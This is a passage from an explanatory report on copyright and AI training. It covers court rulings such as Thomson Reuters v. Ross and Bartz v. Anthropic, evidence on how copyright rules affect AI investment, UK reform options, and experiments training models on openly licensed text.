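| Producing output | Anything in the output that matches a protected work | Whether the output is too close to the original | Filter the output or pay for what it shows |

Claims over the training stage matter most for the pace of automation. A developer that is liable only for how it obtained its books can pay damages and buy books next time, but one that needs permission to train must deal with a great many owners, any of whom can refuse.

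Courts also disagree about whether the finished model is itself a copy. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not a copy of the Getty Images photographs used to train it, because the model did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, since simple prompts made the models reproduce them. On the Munich court's view, a developer can't avoid a country's copyright law just by training elsewhere, because offering the model in that country brings the copies into it.

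### What Ross Intelligence built

To learn how courts have answered a question, lawyers need the relevant passages from among millions of judicial opinions. Nobody owns copyright in the opinions. Thomson Reuters sells access to them through its subscription service Westlaw, along with material that its editors write. This material includes headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in an opinion, each linked to the passage it summarises.

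Ross grew out of an IBM competition that three computer science students at the University of Toronto entered. The appeals court's opinion, Montgomery-Reeves's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), describes the product as a search engine that took a legal question in ordinary language and answered with passages from about ten million judicial opinions. It was not generative AI, which creates new text, pictures or music.

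Ross's program had to learn which passages answer which questions, so the company needed thousands of questions paired with good and bad answers. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to Judge Bibas's trial ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2025).

Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from LegalEase. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters wrote many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passages were most often those Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. In an example Bibas made up to show how close the wording could be, a court defines originality in one sentence, the headnote shortens it, and the memo restates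 the headnote as a question with almost no other change.

Ross's customers never saw a headnote. The program had nevertheless learned from the Westlaw editors' judgement about which passage settles which point.

Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross shut its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The first big ruling came in 2023 and left most of the dispute to a jury. If Ross's explanation is right, legal costs closed the company before any judge had decided whether it had infringed copyright. But Ross was a new firm competing with Westlaw, and it might have failed without the lawsuit.

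Thomson Reuters also sold automated legal research. It had used its headnotes to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search function it launched in 2018. Its lawyers later complained to the appeals court that Ross's copying had deprived it of the exclusive use of its content for training AI. The refusal to license therefore looks like the behaviour of Owens's company, which kept its best bottle machine for itself after 1924. Lawyers could still get AI search from Westlaw, but they had one fewer supplier.

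### Why the courts ruled against Ross

The first of the four fair use factors is the purpose of the use, especially whether it is "transformative", roughly meaning that it adds something new or serves a different end. The other factors are the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and how the use affects the market for the original.

Bibas first had to decide whether copyright protected the headnotes, because many of them closely follow a court's own words. He compared an editor to a sculptor, who makes something original by choosing what to cut away from a block of marble. In 2023 he had left this question to a jury. While preparing for the trial, scheduled for August 2024, he decided that he had been wrong and postponed the trial.

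In February 2025 Bibas held that Ross had infringed 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes in Thomson Reuters's claim, and he left the rest for trial. He compared headnotes, memo questions and opinions one by one and counted only headnotes whose copying was too obvious for a jury to doubt. The 2,243 headnotes correspond to about 9 percent of the 25,000 memos.

Bibas also rejected Ross's fair use defence. The second and third factors favoured Ross, but the first and fourth favoured Thomson Reuters, and Bibas considered the fourth, market harm, the most important. Sookman (2025), in *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*, quotes his passage on market harm, which covers both legal-research platforms, where Ross and Westlaw competed, and a potential market in "data to train legal AIs".

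Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross exactly this kind of data, but that did not hurt its case on that second market. The fourth factor covers markets that creators would in general develop, and an owner can develop one by using its data itself. Ross also accused Thomson Reuters of copyright misuse, a defence that applies when an owner uses its copyright against the public interest, typically to stifle competition. Bibas rejected that defence too.

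Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reports Ross's argument that using the headnotes had "radically promoted scientific progress" and widened access to justice. Some newer firms in the business supported Ross in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). At the hearing in June 2026, Ross's lawyer said that the fair use ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit transcript, 2026). *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges spent much of the hearing asking whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw.

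On 29 September 2026, the court upheld Bibas's decision in the first US appeals court ruling on copyright and AI training. Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the reasoning on each factor. Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only inside its training process, whereas Westlaw showed them to lawyers. The judges considered this difference minor because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law.

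Ross also relied on earlier cases in which courts had allowed copying for a technical purpose. In the Google Books case, Google had scanned whole libraries to build a search tool, but that tool could lead readers to buy the books, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. In several software cases, programmers had needed to copy code to make programs work together. Ross could have written its own questions from ten million free opinions, but it used headnotes because that was quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." A judge had made much the same point to the Royal company in the 1912 piano-roll case.

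On the third factor, the judges were harder on Ross than Bibas had been. Ross said it had taken only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, a share that matches the 21,787 headnotes in the full claim. The 2,243 in the ruling come to about 0.008 percent. But the judges treated each headnote as a complete work and asked whether Ross had needed to take any. They also noted that Ross staff had tried to get into Westlaw by misrepresenting who they were, with one posing as a lawyer working alone.

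### Whether the ruling reaches generative AI

The appeals court noted that Ross's product was not generative, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other AI cases to test the reach of the court's reasoning almost immediately.

Some of the reasoning could hurt chatbot developers. If judges look at the final purpose of a product rather than the training step, a chatbot that answers questions about the news may seem to serve the same purpose as the newspaper articles it was trained on. The reasoning about necessity could help developers. Ross had a free substitute for the headnotes, but a chatbot developer can argue that text old enough to be out of copyright will not teach a model how people write today. Publishers would reply that the developer could have bought a licence.

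Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writes for the Copyright Alliance, which campaigns for copyright owners. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Authors Alliance also thinks the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect words if there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force, since a headnote has to state the law accurately and editors generally follow the court's language. If the objection is right, companies that summarise public documents own more than they should, and anyone automating work with those documents has to work around their copyrights.

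The decision may not be final. Ross said in October that it would seek a new hearing, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Plans To Seek New Hearing In Copyright Fight* (2026).

### Bartz v. Anthropic and the pirated library

Two federal judges in California ruled on generative AI within days of each other in June 2025, and both mostly favoured the developer. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. They did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, so the case concerned only the first two stages of copying.

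Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative, as Dorrell reports in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*. Alsup compared Claude to a reader who wants to become a writer and uses other people's books "to turn a hard corner and create something different". He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them as a permanent library, including some it had decided not to train on. Alsup held that fair use did not cover this library.

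The pirated books exposed Anthropic to very large damages under US law. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The case came to cover roughly 480,000 books, so the total could have ranged from about $360 million to about $72 billion. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and that the court gave its final approval in July 2026.

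The settlement is the largest sum yet paid over AI training, but it did little to limit the technology, because Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. The amount is also a poor measure of what the books were worth as training data, because Anthropic faced statutory damages for piracy. A developer that buys its books would avoid those damages if other judges agree with Alsup that training on them is fair use.

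### Kadrey v. Meta and the flood of machine-made works

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued over books that Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled that the training was fair use. Unlike Alsup, he treated the downloads as part of the training rather than as a separate wrong, although he left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

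The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected the first argument because Meta's expert could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the books. He considered the second circular, since authors can lose a fee for training only if the law entitles them to one. Bibas had accepted a version of the fee argument when he took into account the market for data to train legal AIs.

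Chhabria thought the authors would have had a much stronger argument in what lawyers call market dilution, which is that AI can harm authors without copying their sentences if it lets people produce huge numbers of competing books. He suspected that the damage would vary by type of book, with ordinary romance and spy novels more exposed than the work of famous writers, and he worried about unknown authors who might never sell enough to keep writing. He wrote that models that create "a potentially endless stream of competing works" would often fail the fair use test. But the authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution, and Meta won because they "made the wrong arguments".

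Alsup had already dismissed the idea, saying the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write would lead to an explosion of competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching schoolchildren is not comparable to using a product that lets one person generate countless works in a fraction of the usual time. Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, told Dorrell that copyright is not meant to protect creators from competition, and he expects market harm to matter less in future cases than whether training is transformative.

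Market dilution is the argument in this litigation closest to Coke's argument against the fulling mill. A court that accepts it would weigh the harm a machine's output does to people in the same trade, even if the output copies no one's work. The resemblance is limited, because dilution counts only if the developer copied protected works. A model trained entirely on licensed or out-of-copyright books could legally flood the market. Chhabria's stated concern was also with preserving the incentive to write, the usual purpose of copyright, rather than jobs as such.

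He called it ridiculous to suggest that a ruling for authors would stop AI, because companies that hope to earn billions or trillions of dollars from their models would find a way to pay. That may well be true of Meta, but Ross was a much smaller company, and it closed with the question of payment unsettled.

### Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice received its first generative AI case from a Hungarian court in 2025. The Hungarian news publisher Like Company had sued Google after the Gemini chatbot summarised one of the publisher's articles. The Hungarian judges asked whether training a model counts as copying and, if so, whether the EU's exception for text and data mining covers it. They also asked whether Google is responsible when a chatbot's answer repeats part of an article.

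In his 2026 opinion, Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges that training involves copying, but they are free to disagree. They do not seem to have ruled yet, because *Beyond AI News Summaries* (Fernández Carballo, 2026) still discussed the opinion as a significant development in late November.

If the judges agree with Szpunar, European developers will depend on the text and data mining exception for any protected work they have not licensed, and what matters in practice will be whether the publisher has properly opted out. A European publisher could settle the matter in advance with a notice on its website, whereas an American one has to persuade a judge that training is not fair use, which may take years. Whether such notices reduce investment in AI or only lead to more licence deals depends on how copyright owners use them.

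### The cases still pending

American courts had not settled whether training AI on copyrighted works is legal by 5 November 2026, according to Williams. Dorrell counted more than 50 US copyright cases against technology companies, and Guo (2026) reports in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2026* that copyright owners filed new cases that month.

The most prominent case is *New York Times v. OpenAI*, which a New York court is handling together with suits from authors and other news publishers. The combined cases, which also name Microsoft, were still pending in November. The Times has evidence that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles almost word for word under certain conditions. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Dorrell that this evidence makes the Times's claim stronger than many others because it suggests that the model learned the reporters' wording and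 not only facts or a general style.

The Times case could therefore depend on ChatGPT's output as well as its training. If OpenAI loses only because ChatGPT sometimes reproduces articles, it can block those answers and keep the model. A ruling that the training itself was unlawful would be far more serious, because nobody knows how to cleanly remove one newspaper's influence from a trained model, and training a replacement is expensive. Ross's experience shows that a developer without OpenAI's money might go out of business before getting either ruling.

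### What the people suing want

Most plaintiffs have asked for money, control over their work, or both. The New York Times said in its 2023 complaint that it had spent months trying to negotiate a fair price with OpenAI and Microsoft. It claimed billions of dollars in damages and asked the court to order the destruction of models built with its articles. Such an order would slow OpenAI down, but destroying infringing copies is a standard remedy in US copyright law, and the threat helps in a negotiation. The Times has since signed a licensing deal with a technology company, which suggests that it objects more to the terms on which AI companies use its articles than to AI itself.

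Other large copyright owners have openly supported AI while defending their copyrights. When Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025, Disney's chief lawyer said the company was "bullish on the promise of AI technology" but objected to piracy. After the September ruling, a Thomson Reuters spokesperson told Reuters that respect for copyright protects the material behind the company's own "fiduciary-grade AI solutions". These companies use AI or expect to profit from it, and have no obvious reason to want less automation.

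Authors and artists care more about consent, and some of them link it to their jobs. In 2023 thousands of writers signed an Authors Guild letter that asked AI companies to get permission before using their work and to pay for past and future use. Since October 2024, tens of thousands of musicians, actors and writers have signed a statement that calls unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of creative people and says it must not be permitted. A general right to refuse could slow AI if enough people used it. But the statement's organiser, the composer Ed Newton-Rex, also runs a scheme that certifies AI models trained with permission, so he at least accepts AI on those terms.

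Unions have come closest to asking for less automation, mainly through bargaining. Before its 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America demanded that studios not use AI to write scripts or train AI on its members' scripts. The agreement that ended the strike stopped studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or forcing writers to use AI. It did not ban training on members' scripts, but it preserved the guild's right to object later.

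Copyright would not have let the screenwriters block training on their scripts, because the studios usually own the scripts. The editors who wrote Westlaw's headnotes were in a similar position. Ross trained its product on their work without their employer's permission, and WestSearch Plus was trained on it with that permission, but the editors had no right to grant or refuse either use.

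## Whether copyright rules change where and how much firms invest

American courts are still deciding whether developers may train AI on copyrighted works. Legislatures can settle this in advance by writing an exception into copyright law, as Japan and Singapore did, partly to attract AI companies. If copyright holds back investment in AI, countries that relaxed it should have gained some. However, that investment may have moved there from stricter countries. Such a shift matters a great deal to governments, but it has little effect on automation if firms everywhere keep buying the same software.

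### Japan and Singapore

Japan amended its Copyright Act in 2018, and Article 30-4 now allows copying to extract information when nobody is reading or watching the work for its own sake. According to Maastricht University's *Text- and data mining beyond borders* (2024), the reasoning is that copyright protects the enjoyment of an author's expression, which mining a text for facts does not involve. The exception does not cover copying that would unreasonably harm the owner. Generative AI may exceed that limit, since people enjoy the pictures it makes and may choose them over the originals.

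Singapore followed in 2021 with section 244 of its new Copyright Act, which requires developers to have lawful access to a work but doesn't let the owner opt out. It is among the loosest such laws, and the UK government's assessment of possible reforms, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses it as the example of a broad exception. Such exceptions still have limits, as the title of The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) indicates.

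There is little evidence that either law brought in investment. *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, quotes Andres Guadamuz's view that Japan's exception has made the country an attractive place for AI research with no clear harm to its creative industries. It gives no investment figures. The UK government describes the UK as the world's third-largest destination for AI investment, although UK law allows data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. Japan ranked lower, despite having a larger economy and a looser law.

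Japan and Singapore might have attracted even less investment without their reforms, so the ranking doesn't show that the reforms failed. The effect of the reforms is also hard to isolate. Japan had allowed some copying for computer analysis since 2010, and Singapore had had a version of fair use since 2006. Generative AI then took off worldwide in late 2022, so investment would probably have risen in both countries under the old laws too.

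### Comparing many countries

Palmedo (2017), in *R&D Spending and Patenting in the Technology Hardware Sector*, compared makers of computers, phones, semiconductors and other electronics from 2000 to 2014. Seven countries had American-style fair use laws by 2014: the United States, the Philippines, Singapore, Israel, Taiwan, Malaysia and South Korea. Palmedo estimated that firms spent 5.25 percent more on research and development if their home country had fair use, after controlling for workforce, sales, national income per head, and lasting differences between countries. Excluding American firms, about a quarter of the sample, raised the estimate to 6.16 percent.

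Allowing for lasting differences between countries is sensible, but it means the United States, which had fair use throughout, adds almost nothing to the estimate. The result depends on the few countries that changed their law during the period. South Korea's fair use rule, for example, took effect in March 2012 along with its trade agreement with the United States, and that agreement could have affected electronics firms in other ways.

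Palmedo also counted US patents granted to electronics firms from other countries. Firms from countries with fair use received more, but the link was weak and could plausibly be due to chance. In both tests, other factors seemed to matter more than copyright, and a firm's size and income were the main influences on research spending. Under the proposed mechanism, which has little to do with AI training, people who can freely copy and share music or video have more reason to buy devices, so device makers have more reason to develop them.

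Flynn and Palmedo (2017) found that broader rights to use copyrighted works were associated with more high-technology industry and more scholarly publication, and found no evidence of lost revenue in publishing or entertainment. In a related working paper, they disclose that Google funded their university programme and say that no funder influenced their findings.

Peukert's 2025 conference paper, *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI research papers, open-source projects, patents and new ventures across countries. In a summary for CEPA, a think tank, he reports that countries with permissive copyright rules produced 38 percent more AI patents and 32 percent more AI ventures each month than restrictive ones, after allowing for income, population and research spending. The permissive group includes the United States and Japan, and the restrictive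 group includes most of South America. These groups also differ in many ways he did not allow for, such as access to venture capital and the strength of their universities.

Peukert also classed the UK as permissive, so it was already in the group with the higher figures. His comparison therefore does not show what the UK would gain from loosening its law, although the UK government cites the study as evidence of what a broad exception might bring.

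In his later study for the European Parliament, Peukert estimates that research output, patents and new ventures grow about 0.5 percent faster in countries with data-mining exceptions. If that is a yearly figure, a country would need about 65 years to build a 38 percent lead, so most of the gap would have to come from something else. He warns that a cross-country study can hardly separate the effects of copyright from those of other factors.

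CCIA has also published a comparison, which, according to the UK government, shows that AI investment is more intensive in countries with flexible copyright than in similarly developed countries with stricter rules. The government adds that this does not prove copyright is the cause.

Investment may even influence copyright law, because large technology companies lobby for broad exceptions. A government keen enough on AI to change its copyright law will probably also pay for computers and research. The American lead in AI would produce a strong correlation between fair use and investment even if fair use had no effect. Adding more years or firms to the data doesn't solve this, because only a handful of countries have changed their law.

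### Venture capital after the Cablevision ruling

A surprise court ruling makes a better natural experiment than a national law that legislators have debated for years. In 2006 Cablevision, an American cable company, announced a video recorder that would keep customers' recordings on the company's servers instead of in a box at home. Television and film companies sued, and a trial judge ruled against Cablevision in 2007. In August 2008 a federal appeals court in New York reversed the decision. The ruling reduced the legal risk for other firms that stored customers' files remotely, a business now known as cloud computing.

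Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, studied how venture capital funds reacted. They compared the change in investment in cloud computing firms in the United States with the change in the European Union, where the ruling did not apply:

effect = (US after − US before) − (EU after − EU before)

Suppose investment rose from $100 million to $180 million in the United States and from $50 million to $70 million in the EU. The method uses the EU's $20 million increase as an estimate of how much US investment would have grown without the ruling, and attributes the other $60 million to the ruling. Using the real figures, Lerner and Rafert estimated that the ruling, together with opposite decisions in France and Germany, led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra US investment over two and a half years.

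The European decisions offered a second test. Judges in Paris ruled against Wizzgo, an online recording service, in 2008, and the service shut down. Venture capital for cloud firms in France and Germany then fell relative to the rest of the EU. Lerner and Rafert also found that the American increase was largest in the regions and sectors that the Cablevision ruling affected most.

Copyright rules could plausibly affect investment because investors fear being drawn into lawsuits, as some told researchers they had. They had reason to, because record companies had sued the investors behind the music-sharing service Napster, who settled in 2006 and 2007 for a nine-figure sum, by one estimate. Start-ups could in theory have bought licences, but investors said that negotiating them was prohibitively expensive.

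The ruling came a few weeks before the financial crisis became acute in September 2008. If the crisis hurt European venture capital more than American, the estimated effect of copyright would include that difference. Lerner and Rafert's comparison between American court regions helps with this problem because those regions shared one national economy.

The dollar figure may also overstate the growth in total investment. If a fund moves $100 million from a German start-up to an American one, US investment rises by $100 million and European investment falls by the same amount. The formula then gives an effect of $200 million, although total investment hasn't changed. Lerner and Rafert add that they did not measure how the rulings affected investment by established firms or the creation of new works.

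Intellectual Property Watch's *Less copyright liability seen boosting cloud computing investment* (2011) reported that CCIA, whose members included Google and Microsoft, had paid for Lerner's original version of the study. CCIA also helped to fund the 2015 version, alongside Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse. CCIA had an obvious interest in the result, but the study is much better designed than the cross-country studies. It is good evidence that copyright risk can put investors off start-ups, at least when one ruling changes that risk sharply.

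### Four options for the UK

The UK Parliament required the government to assess the economic effects of four options for AI training, and the government published its assessment in March 2026.

| Option | Expected effect on AI firms | Expected effect on creative industries |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the law alone | Little or no training of large general models in the UK | Licensing grows, but the best deals may go to large owners |
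| Require licences in all cases, even for models trained abroad and sold in the UK | Higher costs, and some developers may delay or withdraw their models | More licence income, unless developers withdraw |
| Allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out | The largest gain, though energy costs and other barriers remain | Probably less licence income and less reason to invest |
| Allow data mining unless the owner opts out | A smaller gain, which shrinks as more owners opt out | Could go either way |

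The government put no money values on these effects and chose none of the options, saying that the evidence and other countries' laws were changing too quickly. It had originally preferred the exception with an opt-out. *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, a summary by the law firm RPC, reports that only 3 percent of respondents to the consultation supported that option, while 81 percent wanted stronger copyright. Respondents chose to take part, so those percentages reflect how well creative workers had organised and don't measure what either rule would do to the economy.

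Existing UK law seems to affect where developers train their largest models. The government knows of none trained in a UK data centre, though UK-based firms have developed such models and trained them abroad. The UK's share of notable AI models fell from about 11 percent in 2010–14 to about 3 percent in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025, but the government says energy costs and a shortage of computing power may also explain this.

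The rest of the industry grew quickly under the same law. The UK's AI firms contributed about £12 billion to the economy in 2024, more than double the 2023 figure. In one survey, about a third of AI start-ups were considering leaving the country. More than a quarter cited better funding or a larger market as a reason, and just over a tenth cited regulation of any kind.

The assessment's most useful figures for automation are on firms' use of AI. A quarter of UK businesses used AI in December 2025, up from 16 percent in January. In an official survey, 3 percent of businesses said regulation was holding back their use of AI. Of those, 37 percent, or about 1 percent of all businesses, named copyright risk. In a separate government study, the main obstacles were that firms saw no need for AI or lacked the skills to use it.

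In a survey for Microsoft by the consultancy Public First, about 7 percent of firms both did some text and data mining and said that legal risks were a barrier to using more AI. They made up 39 percent of the 19 percent of firms that already did such mining. But legal risks include data protection and much else besides copyright. The 1 percent figure is also limited, because it describes a country where firms can freely buy models trained elsewhere. Under the option that requires licences for imported models too, far more firms might notice copyright, since some products could become more expensive or disappear. Meta cancelled the European release of one of its Llama models in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

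The broad exception might also do little for users. If developers still train most large models in other countries, UK offices will get the same tools at about the same price regardless of UK law on training. The gain would be greater for small UK firms that adapt models with outside data, because they may be unable to move that work abroad.

### The cost of training data

The government also compared global spending on AI training datasets in 2024 (about £2.2 billion) with total global investment in AI that year (about £197 billion). The first was roughly 1 percent of the second, and the government concluded that training data was not the most significant cost of producing AI. That is right about present costs, but it doesn't show that full licensing would be cheap.

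The £2.2 billion is what buyers paid while developers were taking most of their text and pictures from the web for free. A law that required a licence for everything would change both the price of licences and the number of works that needed one. The £197 billion, which comes from a Stanford University report, is also a poor basis for comparison because it appears to include company takeovers and so covers much more than the cost of building models.

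Estimates of what a single model costs also leave out payments to copyright owners. For several well-known models, Peukert reports that staff made up 29 to 49 percent of development costs, computer hardware 47 to 65 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. The researchers who made these estimates counted data only through the computing needed to process it, so the share for licence fees would be zero however high the fees rose.

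Book prices give a rough range for what licensing training data could cost. The UK government cites a report that HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft paid authors $2,500 a book. At that price, authors would receive $1.2 billion for the roughly 480,000 books in the Anthropic settlement. Paying the same for each of the seven million pirated copies that Anthropic downloaded would cost $17.5 billion, about six times the dataset market in 2024, though that collection probably included many duplicates. Neither sum includes publishers' shares or the cost of licensing websites, music or pictures.

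Developers facing such a bill would buy fewer books and look for substitutes, because each extra batch of data improves a model less than the one before. That would limit what owners could charge. Full licensing would then burden developers partly through payments and partly through weaker models, and the 1 percent ratio does not measure either.

### The dispute over the modelling

Other groups have been more willing than the government to estimate the effects of a change in UK law. Europe Economics, a consultancy working for CCIA, estimated that AI investment that relies on data mining would be 17 to 38 percent lower without an exception for commercial use. Public First, working for Microsoft, put the loss in AI's contribution to GDP at 43 percent. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, predicted large losses if the UK required full licensing.

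The News Media Association and two other publishing bodies commissioned a rebuttal from the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum, which the association summarises in *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law* (2026). The reviewers objected that all three studies treated copyright as the main constraint on AI and neglected skills, energy, land and computing power. They also said that none of them counted losses in the creative industries or allowed for a growing market in licences.

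CCIA replied that the studies covered only what an exception would do for AI, and that the government could add up the other effects itself. It also said that the studies had accounted for other constraints. Europe Economics and Public First started from existing activity, which already reflects high energy prices. The Centre for British Progress assumed that the government would remove the other obstacles.

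That is a large assumption. The Centre for British Progress compared AI investment in the UK and the EU with investment in the United States, and most of the gap could have other causes. The Europe Economics figures rely partly on a survey of AI developers and investors, 66 percent of whom said that projects would have to move abroad if other countries protected data mining and the UK did not. Those respondents may know their business best, but they would also benefit from an exception, and their answers don't commit them to moving any projects.

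The publishers' main figure considerably overstates the size of the industries they want to protect. The News Media Association says the creative industries contribute about £146 billion to the economy, but according to the UK government, £62 billion of that comes from software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers.

CCIA's best point on licensing is that every deal the publishers cited involved at least one American company, although American developers claim a right to train without permission. An exception and a licensing market can evidently coexist. But those deals were made while American law was unsettled, and a developer that might lose in court has a reason to buy a licence. Fewer developers might do so if Parliament guaranteed them the right to train for free.

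Loosening copyright could also reduce investment in new works, an effect the AI-side estimates leave out. Peukert reviews four studies of stock-photo platforms, which found that people's contributions fell by about 20 percent after a platform used their pictures for AI or began to accept AI-made ones. After Unsplash released its images for commercial AI use, for example, people uploaded fewer and less varied photos. None of the studies could determine whether contributors objected to unpaid use or expected AI to take their customers, and a copyright rule could address only the first motive.

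Older evidence also suggests that creators respond to copyright. After Napoleon brought French copyright law to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. Later extensions of copyright in existing works mostly raised prices. Peukert therefore favours a compulsory licence that pays for new work over a free exception or a requirement to negotiate every licence.

A fuller calculation might not settle the argument. The economist Towse points out in *Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI* that the UK has decades of data on its creative industries but only a few years of data on AI. The government's forecast that AI firms will add £20 billion to £90 billion a year by 2030 depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. It starts from £11.8 billion in 2024 and assumes growth of 10 percent a year for the low figure and 40 percent for the high one, rates the government based on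 earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones. Any cost-benefit study that compares such a forecast with the slower growth of publishing or music will tend to favour AI, whatever effect copyright has on either.

### Investment while the lawsuits multiplied

Copyright owners continued to sue AI companies in 2025 and 2026, but spending on AI kept rising. Meta's capital spending, much of it on data centres for AI, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, while authors were suing it over the books used to train Llama. In early 2026 Meta told investors to expect well over $100 billion that year.

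This is strong evidence against the claim that the threat of copyright suits would stop the largest developers from investing, but it doesn't show that copyright had no effect. If the law holds a company's investment growth to 100 percent in a year when it would otherwise have been 120 percent, the company invests about 9 percent less, and nobody could see that in its accounts. Much of the money also pays for computers that run models for customers, which a developer needs wherever its training data came from.

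The lawsuits also don't yet show how requiring developers to get permission would affect investment. Investors have been acting on their expectations of how the cases will end, and neither the rulings on Claude and Llama nor Anthropic's settlement forced a developer to withdraw a model. Spending might respond differently to a final ruling that training itself needs a licence.

The lawsuits may still have deterred small firms, for which fixed legal costs are the greatest burden. Losing a start-up would barely change total investment, because its whole budget is tiny beside the cost of one data centre. Venture capital is more sensitive to such losses, which is one reason Lerner and Rafert could find an effect after a ruling about video recorders.

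## How AI developers work around limits on training data

Copyright slows AI development only if developers have no good substitute for the works it prevents them from using. They can use text that is free for anyone to use, skip websites whose owners object, buy second-hand books, train one model on text written by another, or train in a country with looser laws. Researchers have tested some of these options by training similar models on different collections of text.

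### Openly licensed and public-domain text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered about eight terabytes of text for *The Common Pile v0.1*, all of it either out of copyright or licensed by its owners for anyone to use for any purpose. The text comes from 30 sources, including research papers, court opinions, patents, old books and Wikipedia, but nearly two-thirds of it is software code. Removing duplicates, poor-quality text and most of the code left 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

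They used this text to train two models named Comma, each with seven billion parameters. They trained one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion, repeating much of the text many times for both. The table compares the Comma models with models of about the same size whose developers did not limit themselves to open text. Scores are percentages, and the average covers eleven tests.

| Model | Tokens read | Average | Academic knowledge | Everyday situations | Programming |
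|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (2023) | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma, shorter training | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| Comma, longer training | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

The Comma models slightly beat Meta's Llama models on average, but the comparison favors them because methods for choosing and cleaning text had improved since 2023. In a fairer test, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from different collections. The model trained on open text scored 40.8 on average, compared with 43.7 for one trained on FineWeb, a modern collection of ordinary web pages. The open-text model did just as well on academic knowledge but much worse on everyday situations, possibly because open text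 contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

Quantity is a bigger problem. Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on about 78 times as many tokens as the cleaned open collection contains, although other models generated some of that text. It was a small model even when it came out, and the leading models of late 2026 are far ahead of it. Open text was therefore enough to match models from 2023, which are far behind the frontier. The supply is growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from after 2020, but it would have to grow enormously to replace the rest of the web.

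Open text requires legal work too. People often repost protected works under licences they had no right to grant, so the team checked the thousand largest websites by hand and rejected some popular datasets. Many open licences also require users to credit the author, but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer back to the documents behind it.

### Leaving out websites that object

A less drastic restriction is to train on everything except sites whose owners have opted out. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects a model's performance. They removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 from a large collection of educational web pages, which cut the text by 8 percent. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other using the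 reduced version.

The model with the full collection averaged 42.5 percent on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the other averaged 42.8. Removing another 1,158 news publishers gave a score of 42.6, and differences this small are probably noise.

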